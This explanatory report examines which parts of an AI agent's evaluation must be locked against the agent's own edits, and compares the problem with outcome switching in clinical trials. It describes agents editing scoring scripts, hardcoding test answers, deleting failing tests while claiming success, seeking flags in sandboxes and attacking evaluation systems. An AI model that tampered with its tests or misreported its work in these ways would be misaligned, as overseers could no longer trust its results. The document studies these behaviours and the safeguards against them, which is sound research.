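# Which parts of an AI agent's evaluation must be locked against the agent's own edits

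## What is an agent's evaluation setup, and how can the agent come to edit it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a program, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops. Companies and researchers use agents to write software, train smaller models and analyse data, and they commonly judge the work with an automatic test. The test and the instructions that set the target are also files, so an agent with permission to edit files can sometimes edit the test. After that, a higher score no longer shows better work. Medicine has long dealt with a similar problem, because researchers who run a clinical trial can change its plan, or which outcome they report, after data have begun to come in.

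### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue that it becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the agent harness, gives it at least a memory that carries information from one call to the next and tools that act on something outside the model. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used harnesses. A harness runs in a loop. It sends the model the task and the record so far, the model replies with a request, such as to open a file, and the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The harness also sets the agent's permissions and the limits of its sandbox, the walled-off part of the computer in which its commands run. The harness's design can greatly affect performance. Gertler and colleagues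 cite a benchmark of mobile-app programming on which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

A different piece of software runs and scores the agent's work. Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls it an evaluation harness. It is also called a test harness, and it includes the scoring code, the test data and the settings. Engineers often shorten both "agent harness" and "test harness" to "harness". In the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, an agent harness makes the agent run, while a test harness runs a fixed set of scenarios and records the scores.

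In practice, the agent harness and the test harness are harder to tell apart, because an agent harness usually contains tests of its own. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists "verification and recovery" among the agent harness's four main parts. Before the agent stops, the harness may run the project's tests and send any failure back for repair. Those checks help the agent find its mistakes, but the test harness determines whether the work has succeeded.

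The evaluation setup consists of the test harness and two written parts, the brief and the success criteria. The brief is the task given to the agent, with its requirements and limits. The success criteria are the measure, threshold and decision rule that determine whether the work succeeded, for instance "accuracy, at least 92%, on the final version".

### Why the test lies within reach

Agents normally work in a folder, called the workspace, that holds everything the job needs. Some benchmarks keep the decisive test elsewhere. The harness of SWE-bench, a well-known set of software bugs, runs the tests on the agent's change after the agent has finished. Many other jobs lack this separation. An agent that improves a program step by step has to measure each attempt, so the scoring script goes where the agent can run it. Keeping everything in one place also simplifies the setup, as Shah and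 Kathrotia note. In machine-learning work, the scorer is often another script in the project. Each task in *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) came with a training script, an evaluation script and a reference implementation of the metric, and the agent could propose changes to all three.

In long projects, more of the evaluation is kept in the folder. A talk summary from the developers' conference AI Engineer (2026) describes a method in which a first session turns a vague request, such as building a web browser, into a list of features, a progress file and flags that record which features pass their tests. Later sessions read these files to see what is left to do. The engineers stored the feature list in a structured data format because their models overwrote files in that format less often than ordinary text, but the format does not prevent destructive edits.

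Removing the agent's editing tool would not be enough to protect such files, because a program that the agent writes can overwrite them as easily as an editor can. The US standards institute NIST says that the ability to write and run code opens up many unintended solutions.

### A spam filter as the running example

Suppose a company's spam filter classifies 900 of 1,000 test messages correctly (90%), and an agent must raise this to 920 (92%). The agent's folder holds six files.

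| File | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| `filter.py` | the spam filter | the work itself |
| `train.csv` | labelled messages from which the filter learns | material for the work |
| `test.csv` | the 1,000 test messages with their correct labels | test harness |
| `score.py` | code that runs the filter on the test messages and computes its accuracy | test harness |
| `results.log` | the score of every run | record of the test results |
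| `brief.md` | the task, its limits and the 92% target | brief and success criteria |

To improve the filter, the agent might look through the training messages that the filter gets wrong and find that spammers write "fr3e" and "cl1ck" to slip past it. The agent adds a step to `filter.py` that turns such digits back into letters, and the filter now classifies 925 test messages correctly. The change doesn't refer to the test messages, so the filter will probably do better on future mail too.

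Suppose the agent instead adds a line to `score.py` that skips messages containing unreadable characters. This removes 22 messages from the count, all of which the filter had misclassified. The score becomes 900 out of 978, or 92.02%, so the filter meets the target without catching any more spam than before. A reviewer could easily mistake the line for routine cleanup. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate a more blatant edit, in which two lines inside an otherwise harmless change overwrite the computed accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. The agent could also leave the scoring code alone and write a false figure into `results.log`, or lower the target in `brief.md` to 90%.

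### Tampering, gaming and honest repair

The skipped messages are a case of tampering, which is an unauthorised change to the evaluation setup or its records that makes the result misstate the work. In gaming, the agent also raises the score without doing the intended work, but it leaves the evaluation setup unedited. For example, it might open `test.csv`, pick 20 of the 100 messages that the filter gets wrong, and write their correct labels into `filter.py` as a list of exceptions. The score would rise to exactly 92% with the scoring script and test data unchanged, while accuracy on new mail would stay at 90%. Atinafu and Cohen make much the same distinction between "evaluator tampering" and "leakage", in which the training code reads test data that it should not see.

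This kind of gaming also occurs in ordinary product work. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two coding agents to write a program that recognises which verses of the Quran a person has recited from an error-ridden transcript. The agents could edit only their own solution and its helper files, while the scoring script and instructions were read-only. Over three runs each, Claude Code reached an average error score of 0.078 and Codex 0.007, where an empty program scores 2.0. Much of Codex's lead came from memorised answers. Its three programs each had between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed directly into the code, while Claude Code's had none. The write protection worked as designed but didn't prevent this, because Codex only needed to read the answers to memorise them.

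Tests can also be wrong. Suppose message 417 in `test.csv` is a genuine invoice that somebody labelled as spam. The filter correctly lets it through, but `score.py` counts an error. Correcting the label raises the measured accuracy from 90.0% to 90.1%, which is a truer figure. This is an honest repair if the label really is wrong and someone with authority over the test approves and records the change.

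The approval matters even when the agent is right about the invoice. An agent trying to reach 92% has a reason to look for bad labels among the filter's 100 errors but not among its 900 successes, some of which may count as successes only because the label is wrong. Corrections chosen this way can only raise the score. Askarbekuly and colleagues handled their own case more carefully. Both agents independently flagged one label as probably mistaken. After both studies had ended, the researchers corrected it themselves in a new numbered version of the dataset and stated which results the correction affected.

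These distinctions don't depend on what the agent intended. NIST counts a solution as cheating, which includes both tampering and gaming, if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood, or should have understood, that it did. Wang and colleagues likewise classify an edit by comparing the files before and after it, regardless of motive. So the line that skips unreadable messages is tampering even if the agent thought those messages were damaged test data, and it misleads the company about its filter either way.

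### Locked against whom?

A locked file here means one that the agent being evaluated cannot change, though someone else may be able to. On an ordinary computer, account permissions control this. The agent's account may read `score.py` but not write to it, while an engineer's account may do both. If a file were locked against everyone, nobody could correct errors in it, such as the invoice labelled as spam.

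A description of a lock is therefore incomplete until it says who can change the locked part. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record for agent harnesses that would list which parts may change, who decides this, and how an authorised person can update a protected part. *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which agents can improve other agents and even the system's own code. It argues for dividing authority because an agent that can change the evaluator can improve its score by changing what counts as success. Someone other than the agent doing the optimising should therefore control the specification and the criteria. The six files in the folder do not all need this treatment.

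### Agents that rewrite themselves

The spam-filter agent does one job and affects only the folder. A self-improving agent also rewrites its own harness and passes the changes on to later versions of itself. Shah and Kathrotia describe the usual cycle, in which the system runs the current harness on a set of tasks, looks for recurring failures, proposes changes to the harness code, tries the changed version on other tasks, and adopts it if it does better.

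Some systems are designed to improve an agent by editing its harness, which makes the boundary between that harness and the evaluation harness more important. Shah and Kathrotia define the problem as finding the harness *h* that maximises the expected value of *R*, an outside verifier's verdict on each run (1 for success, 0 for failure). The search may change anything in *h*, including the agent's own checks, but *R* is not part of *h*. If it were, the search could simply choose a verifier that always returns 1. Builders of such systems generally keep the evaluation outside what the agent can edit. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model edits declared parts of its harness while the evaluator and the benchmark's procedure stay fixed. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that rewrite the code for training a model, with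 every score measured outside the code they can edit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) places all its safeguards, including a scan for cheating, in parts that the agent cannot modify.

Self-improvement adds to the danger because later versions of an agent inherit its edits. If an agent wrote the rule about unreadable characters into its own harness, each later version would apply it to every later project, and versions with the rule would tend to be selected because they scored higher. Wang and colleagues looked for this in the published records of several self-improving systems. In the two with the longest runs, of 80 to 100 rounds, suspect edits from the first ten rounds were still active in the final best agent. A language model flagged these edits. In a trial on edits planted by the researchers, it had located about 75% of the bad ones and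 wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless ones, so any single finding may be mistaken. The persistence is harder to explain by such errors, though a harmless edit wrongly flagged early on would also be counted as persisting.

### Two older versions of the problem

The theory of reward tampering predates language-model agents. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied when a program that learns by maximising a numerical reward gains by interfering with the process that produces the reward. They say Jürgen Schmidhuber was perhaps the first to encounter the problem, in 2007. In their example, an agent on a grid is supposed to carry diamonds to a goal area, but two tiles on the grid control how much a diamond and a rock are worth. An agent that only maximises reward does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting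 the rocks too. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function (the counterpart of `score.py`) from tampering with the information fed into it (the counterpart of `test.csv`). They also count preventing the user from correcting the reward function as tampering, but they set aside cases where the agent exploits a badly chosen reward without changing it. Unlike the programs they studied, the spam-filter agent need not receive any reward for reaching 92%. It may still have learned to tamper, since, as NIST observes, models may have had chances to learn such strategies during training.

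The other version is the clinical trial, in which researchers give patients a treatment and compare their results with those of patients who did not receive it. The researchers correspond to the agent, since they do the work and have a stake in the result. The trial's protocol, which fixes its design, outcomes and analysis in advance, corresponds to the agent's brief. The primary outcome, the one result named beforehand on which the conclusion mainly rests, corresponds to the success criteria, and the trial data correspond to the test results in `results.log`. In outcome switching, researchers report outcomes other than those named in advance without saying so. The agent would be doing the same if it reported that the filter now catches 95% of all spam without mentioning that the company had asked for 92% accuracy on all messages, including genuine ones.

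## How often do agents interfere with their own tests?

Researchers cannot count tampering from scores alone, because an agent can get a passing score either by doing the work or by rewriting the test. They have to read the record of what the agent did, or design tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Most studies also count tampering and gaming together, as "cheating" or "reward hacking", and few report how much of the total was tampering.

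### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), which NIST attributes to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, comes closest to measuring test edits in isolation. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A program that follows the written task fails, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut.

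The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, and SWE-bench, where the agent repairs a bug in a large project. Each task had two versions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expected a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stayed and a second one expected a different output for the same input. A language model altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that the known correct repair and an empty repair both failed the altered tests, and discarded the 8.8% of one-off and 3.4% of conflicting alterations that either one passed. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench and did not run this check there.

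The agents had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They could still read and edit the test files, as programmers usually can. They had up to ten attempts and received a report of the failed tests after each one.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 48% and OpenAI's o3 in 39%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated less (54%), o3 cheated more (49%) and Opus 4.1 changed little (50%). All of these models date from 2025. The agents cheated far less on the short LiveCodeBench problems, with GPT-5 at 2.9% in the one-off version. Tool access may be part of the reason, because the agents had a full set of tools for SWE-bench and none for LiveCodeBench.

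Some agents passed by editing the tests, while others altered their own program, for instance to recognise a particular test and return the result it expected. Only test edits can count as tampering in the sense used here, and the rest is gaming. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. For Opus 4.1, that works out to passing roughly 40% of the tasks by editing tests. The figure is approximate because another language model sorted the passes by method.

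Not every edit made the result misleading. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug correctly, worked out that the one test still failing was wrong, and reversed its condition. The edited test was correct, and the agent mentioned the change in its final summary. *ImpossibleBench* counts this as cheating because the agent had ignored instructions to leave the tests alone and to stop if it found a faulty one. Under this report's definitions, it was an unauthorised repair, because the passing result was accurate. The published rates don't separate such repairs from tampering.

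### Hiding the tests, locking them, or offering a way out

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. The researchers compared four versions, all of which forbade editing the tests, on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Under the two loosest versions, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated in more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest version, which also told the agent to stop and explain any faulty test, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The same kind of change had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 went from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50%. The high SWE-bench rates above were measured under strict instructions.

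Limiting access to the tests worked better there. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss. The researchers restored the original tests before scoring, so edits had no effect. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing the tests, but it did not stop an agent from writing a program that recognised them.

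Allowing several submissions raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models, and honest passes on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

The researchers also let agents end the run by submitting a set phrase that asked for human help. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. The strict instructions had already told agents to stop at a faulty test, but in the main experiment an agent that stopped still had to use up its turns, and every failed submission brought another list of failing tests. Part of the cheating therefore came from agents having no way to end the run, and adding one reduced performance on the solvable tasks only slightly.

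### Telling agents not to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions on a larger and newer group of models. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark where agents must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden string called a flag. They audited all 1,518 runs using a language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers. They counted an agent as cheating if it looked up a published solution on the web or searched its own sandbox for the flag or the evaluation's files. Software outside the sandbox checked the flag, so these agents were taking answers rather than changing tests.

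| Instruction | Tasks with an attempt to cheat | Passes | Passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 33.0% | 210 | 78 |
| Standard: solve the task legitimately, don't look up the flag | 18.6% | 204 | 30 |
| Severe: a list of forbidden acts, with automatic failure for any of them | 8.5% | 185 | 11 |

The standard row covers 21 models, because one model hardly acted at all under that instruction.

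Honest passes rose from 132 to 174 under both stricter instructions, so many of the agents that had cheated could do the work. Without an instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat in 65% of tasks and solved only 8 honestly. Under the standard instruction, it tried to cheat in 9% and solved 20 honestly. Gemini 3 Flash cheated more under the standard instruction (70%, up from 30%) but not at all under the severe one, while Grok 4.20 only dropped from 52% to 44% under the severe one. Each of these percentages is based on 23 runs, so one task changes it by more than four points. Under the severe instruction, eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and the remaining attempts relied less on web searches and more on the evaluation's own files.

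Some of the "cheating" in the 33.0% was agents using a permitted tool in a way the evaluators hadn't intended. In that condition, the agents had a web search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. The 8.5% is harder to excuse because the severe instruction listed each forbidden act.

An agent's behavior in a test can depend heavily on whether a rule is stated. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a small chess experiment in which the instructions told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being tested on its "ability to play chess". Astra used a separate chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, Astra used the chess program in none of five games.

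### When agents lack what the task requires

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 12 or 24 hours to program a second agent, which then had to solve hidden problems in areas such as mathematics and software repair. The second agent needed access to a language model, but in eight trials the researchers withheld a working access key. The first agent clearly broke the rules in seven of those trials and produced a valid program without the key in the eighth. The researchers chose this indirect method because agents almost always refused when told outright to attack the evaluation.

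Violations were much rarer in the ordinary runs, which had a working key. An auditing agent flagged five of 117, or about 4%. Eight trials are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The auditor looked for calls to unauthorised models and copied answers as well as interference with the test harness. Scoring ran in a separate container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, and the agent did not raise its test score in any of the five flagged runs.

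*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar case in a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, but it failed and set off a security alert. In a far larger incident in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation jointly attacked outside systems. The evaluation organisation METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Gans and Holden recount in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026) that the agents attacked partly to defeat an automated check they expected on their work.

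### The newest models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

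According to Faisal, Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This was harmful but didn't involve a test. The overall cheating rate doesn't show how many runs involved tampering with the scorer, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is not a rate of test tampering.

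The ranking among the best models is also uncertain, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

*ImpossibleBench* found that more capable models generally cheated more, but later evidence doesn't support this as a rule. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI concludes that training methods matter a great deal. On Gray Swan's scenarios, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

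Even a low rate adds up when an agent runs many times, as self-improving agents do. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each run, the chance that it would cheat at least once in 100 runs would be about 55%.

### Everyday programming

The figures above come from staged tasks. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said the tests were converted. In others, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them anyway. Both categories also include behaviour unrelated to tests, such as falsely claiming that a reviewer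 had approved a change.

Users' complaints are rougher evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 45 of them (1.2%) as test tampering. This is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it misses edited tests that users never noticed.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

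Three audits of the Cybench benchmark found very different rates of cheating. NIST found it in about 0.3% of its logs, an audit called Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis and colleagues found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader definition of cheating. They also initially gave agents no instruction against cheating, whereas other evaluations may include one by default. NIST says its counts reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

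The pressure to cheat varies just as much between studies. *ImpossibleBench* measures what agents do when they cannot pass honestly, which is unusual. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests, but if one task in 50 had such a test, this would add only about one percentage point to its overall cheating rate. Similarly, Lu and colleagues observed seven violations in eight trials where agents had no working key. Averaging those trials with the ordinary runs would give a rate that describes neither group.

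How often agents tamper also depends on whether they can change the scoring code. The Dreadnode agents had no access to the check on their flags, while Atinafu and Cohen's agents could propose changes to the scoring script. A low rate of tampering may therefore reflect restricted access rather than a model's unwillingness to tamper.

Finally, studies differ in how much cheating they miss. *ImpossibleBench* tested how well two Claude models could detect cheating in runs where it had certainly occurred. The models caught 86–89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where they sometimes accepted an agent's plausible excuse for following the faulty test. AISI also used a language model as its monitor and calls its rates lower bounds for this reason. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the problem by planting recognisable shortcuts in ordinary tasks,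 so that a program can count every use of them. However, an agent may also find shortcuts that nobody planted.

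## How does medicine stop trial outcomes from being changed midway, and how well does it work?

A clinical trial can give a misleading result even if nobody alters the data. Trials usually measure many things about each patient, so researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can pick whichever came out best.

### Why a late choice of outcome misleads

Suppose a trial compares a depression drug with a placebo (a dummy pill), and the drug does nothing. The two groups will still differ slightly by chance. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a false success on any single outcome.

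Now suppose the trial measures ten outcomes, such as mood, sleep and appetite. The drug avoids a false success on any one of them with probability 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, so that the result on one gives no information about the others, it avoids a false success on all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false success is therefore about 40%. For *k* outcomes, the chance is

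1 − 0.95^*k*

which comes to 23% for five outcomes and 64% for twenty. Researchers who name mood as the primary outcome before the trial run a 5% risk of a false success. If they wait and report whichever of the ten did best, the risk is eight times as high.

In real trials the risk is usually lower than this. Outcomes are often correlated, since patients who sleep better also tend to be in a better mood, and correlated outcomes provide fewer independent chances of a false positive. Many trials also use a two-sided test, which counts a significant difference in either direction. Only half of the chance findings favour the drug, so the risk is 2.5% for a single outcome and about 22% for the best of ten.

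Statisticians can allow for multiple outcomes by demanding stronger evidence on each one. With ten outcomes, a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%. But readers can make this correction only if they know how many outcomes were measured. Outcome switching hides that number, so an outcome that researchers picked as the best of ten looks the same in print as one they named in advance.

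### How often published outcomes differ from planned ones

Measuring this requires the original plans. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials, including any approved amendments, with the trials' published articles. They found the protocols in the paper files of two Danish ethics committees, which had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995.

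Of these 102 trials, 82 named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article, and in 51 of the 82 (62%) the two documents differed in a major way. In 26 trials the researchers had demoted a planned primary outcome, and in 20 they had left one out of the article. In 12 they had promoted a lesser outcome to primary, and in 11 they had introduced a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. Some trials had more than one of these changes. Researchers had formally amended a primary outcome in only two trials.

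Whether an outcome was reported also depended on its result. For outcomes that measured a treatment's benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high if the result was statistically significant. For outcomes that measured harm, they were 4.7 times as high, though only 18 trials had enough information for that estimate. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers about unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who replied said there were none, but the documents showed unreported outcomes in all 42 trials. Those who later explained missing benefit outcomes most often cited a lack of statistical significance, a lack of clinical importance or a lack of space in the journal. Many may have thought they were just leaving out uninteresting results, but omitting non-significant ones biases the literature whatever the motive.

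By 2015 most leading journals had promised to prevent this. To test whether they did, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), a team at Oxford, checked all 67 trials that five major medical journals published over six weeks, in a study called *COMPare*. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, failing that, the last entry in a public trial registry before that date. They listed every outcome in it and searched the article and its appendices for each one. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior academic then repeated the work. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. If the trial's researchers had changed an outcome and said so, the team counted it as correctly reported.

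The articles omitted 19 of the 97 primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes named in advance. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not declared as new, more than five per trial. The team wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
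| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print its letters. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires researchers to report every planned outcome and explain any change, but some editors defended the articles. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

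The counts have limits. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so for the others the team relied on registry entries, which are shorter and less precise. A missing secondary outcome may be reported in a later article. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether each change made the treatment look better. They cite a 2015 review by Jones and colleagues, in which eight studies examined the direction of the changes and found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

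*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group and collaborators, 2023) gives the most comprehensive estimate. It reviewed 89 articles, nearly all about medicine, and estimates that 29–37% of studies have a discrepancy between registration and publication in a primary outcome, and 50–75% in a secondary one. Results varied so widely that another survey could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes. Many of the articles did not record whether researchers had disclosed their changes, so these figures include both disclosed and undisclosed changes.

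### Study 329

Study 329 shows how much switching outcomes can matter. The drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran the trial in the 1990s to test the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues reported that the drug was safe and effective for this group. In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the original data, following the original protocol wherever they could.

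The trial randomly assigned 275 adolescents to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The protocol named two primary outcomes, both measured after eight weeks. One was the change in each patient's score on the Hamilton scale, which rates depression from 0 to 52. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. The protocol also defined a difference of 4 points on the scale as large enough to matter to patients.

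Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo. Paroxetine's advantage over the placebo was 1.6 points, well short of 4, and chance alone would produce differences this large among the three groups about one time in five. The other primary outcome and all the secondary outcomes in the protocol also showed no significant benefit.

The 2001 article based its favourable conclusion on other outcomes. It reported only four measures as significant, and none of them appeared in any version of the protocol. The company had amended the protocol twice for other reasons, but it never added these four or submitted them to the ethics board. The company's internal report compared the groups on 28 measures. For 28 independent outcomes, the formula gives a 76% chance of at least one false success. The true risk was lower because many of the measures overlapped, but it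 was still far above 5%.

According to the internal report, the four measures came from an analysis plan that the company had written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. If so, nobody could have chosen them by looking at the results. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it. They also argue that researchers may explore outcomes added during a trial but should not use them for its main conclusion.

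The company also departed from the protocol's statistical methods. The protocol called for an overall test across the three groups, with pairs of groups compared only if that test was significant. The 2001 article reported only the pairwise comparisons. Le Noury and colleagues ran the missing overall tests and found none significant, though they acknowledge that statisticians disagree about whether the overall test is necessary.

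The protocol also did not say which dictionary the company should use to classify side effects. The company's own dictionary put suicidal events under "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. With the dictionary that regulators now commonly use, the same events became "suicidal ideation" or "self harm/attempted suicide", and the reanalysis found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine.

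The reanalysis was not entirely neutral, because some of its team had come together out of doubt about the 2001 article. This is partly why the team followed the company's protocol instead of choosing its own methods. The team could check detailed patient records for only 93 of the 275 participants. GSK has denied that the original article was false or misleading.

Correction has been very slow. As Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) recounts, GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. The journal first attached a warning to the article in 2025, 24 years after publication. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction, without ruling on the science. As of April 2026, the journal was still reviewing the article and had not retracted it.

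### Whom each safeguard restrains

Several people in a trial could distort its result, and each safeguard restrains some of them. Three texts from 2025 set out current practice. The International Council for Harmonisation's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* covers how to run a trial, SPIRIT 2025 is a checklist for writing the protocol, and CONSORT 2025 is one for reporting the results.

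**Registration** restrains the trial's sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) and the researchers who write the article. Before enrolling the first patient, they record the trial's main features, including its primary outcome, in a dated entry in a public database. The largest such database, the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition for publishing a trial. The researchers can still change the outcome, but others can discover the change by comparing the article with the registry entry. If SmithKline Beecham had publicly registered its four extra measures before it saw the results, nobody would have needed to ask for a missing plan.

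**The protocol** binds the doctors and staff who carry out the trial as well as the sponsor. An ethics committee reviews it before the trial starts. A vague protocol doesn't stop researchers from changing outcomes, because "improvement in depression" could refer to dozens of measurements. SPIRIT 2025 therefore asks researchers to specify what they will measure for each outcome, how they will express it (for example, as a change from the starting value), how they will combine it across patients, and when they will measure it. In Study 329, the change in total Hamilton score from the start of treatment to week eight met this standard reasonably well, but the classification of side effects did not.

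**Concealed allocation** keeps the doctor who enrols patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who knew it would be the placebo might hold back someone very ill and wait for a place in the drug group. The groups would then differ before treatment began. In Study 329, the company held the random list and sent each site numbered packs of capsules, which the doctors had to hand out in order.

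**Blinding** continues after the patient has joined the trial. It hides the treatment from patients, whose expectations can affect how they feel, and from the doctors who treat and rate them. A rater who hopes that the drug works may score a borderline answer more generously if they know that the patient is taking it. SmithKline Beecham put all the tablets inside identical bluish-green capsules, and doctors could find out what a patient was taking only if a serious side effect made it necessary. Blinding can fail if a drug has noticeable side effects, and it is often impossible for surgery, although allocation can still be concealed. Under E6(R3), sponsors should also design user accounts and data transfers so that they do not reveal the treatments to people who should not know them.

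**The statistical analysis plan** limits the statistician's choices. Even when the outcome is fixed, the statistician must decide how to treat patients who drop out, whom to exclude and which test to use. Each choice can move a borderline result across the 5% significance threshold. Under E9, the council's older guideline on statistics, the sponsor may refine the plan while everyone is still blind to the treatments, but must finish it before unblinding and record the dates of both. Under CONSORT 2025, researchers should say where readers can find the plan and the protocol.

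**An independent data monitoring committee** checks whether a treatment is hurting patients while the sponsor and the doctors normally remain blind. This small group of outside experts looks at the results for each treatment as they build up and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. A sponsor that saw those results itself could adjust the trial to suit them. The committee also has to follow rules, because repeated looks at accumulating data raise the risk of wrongly concluding that a treatment works.

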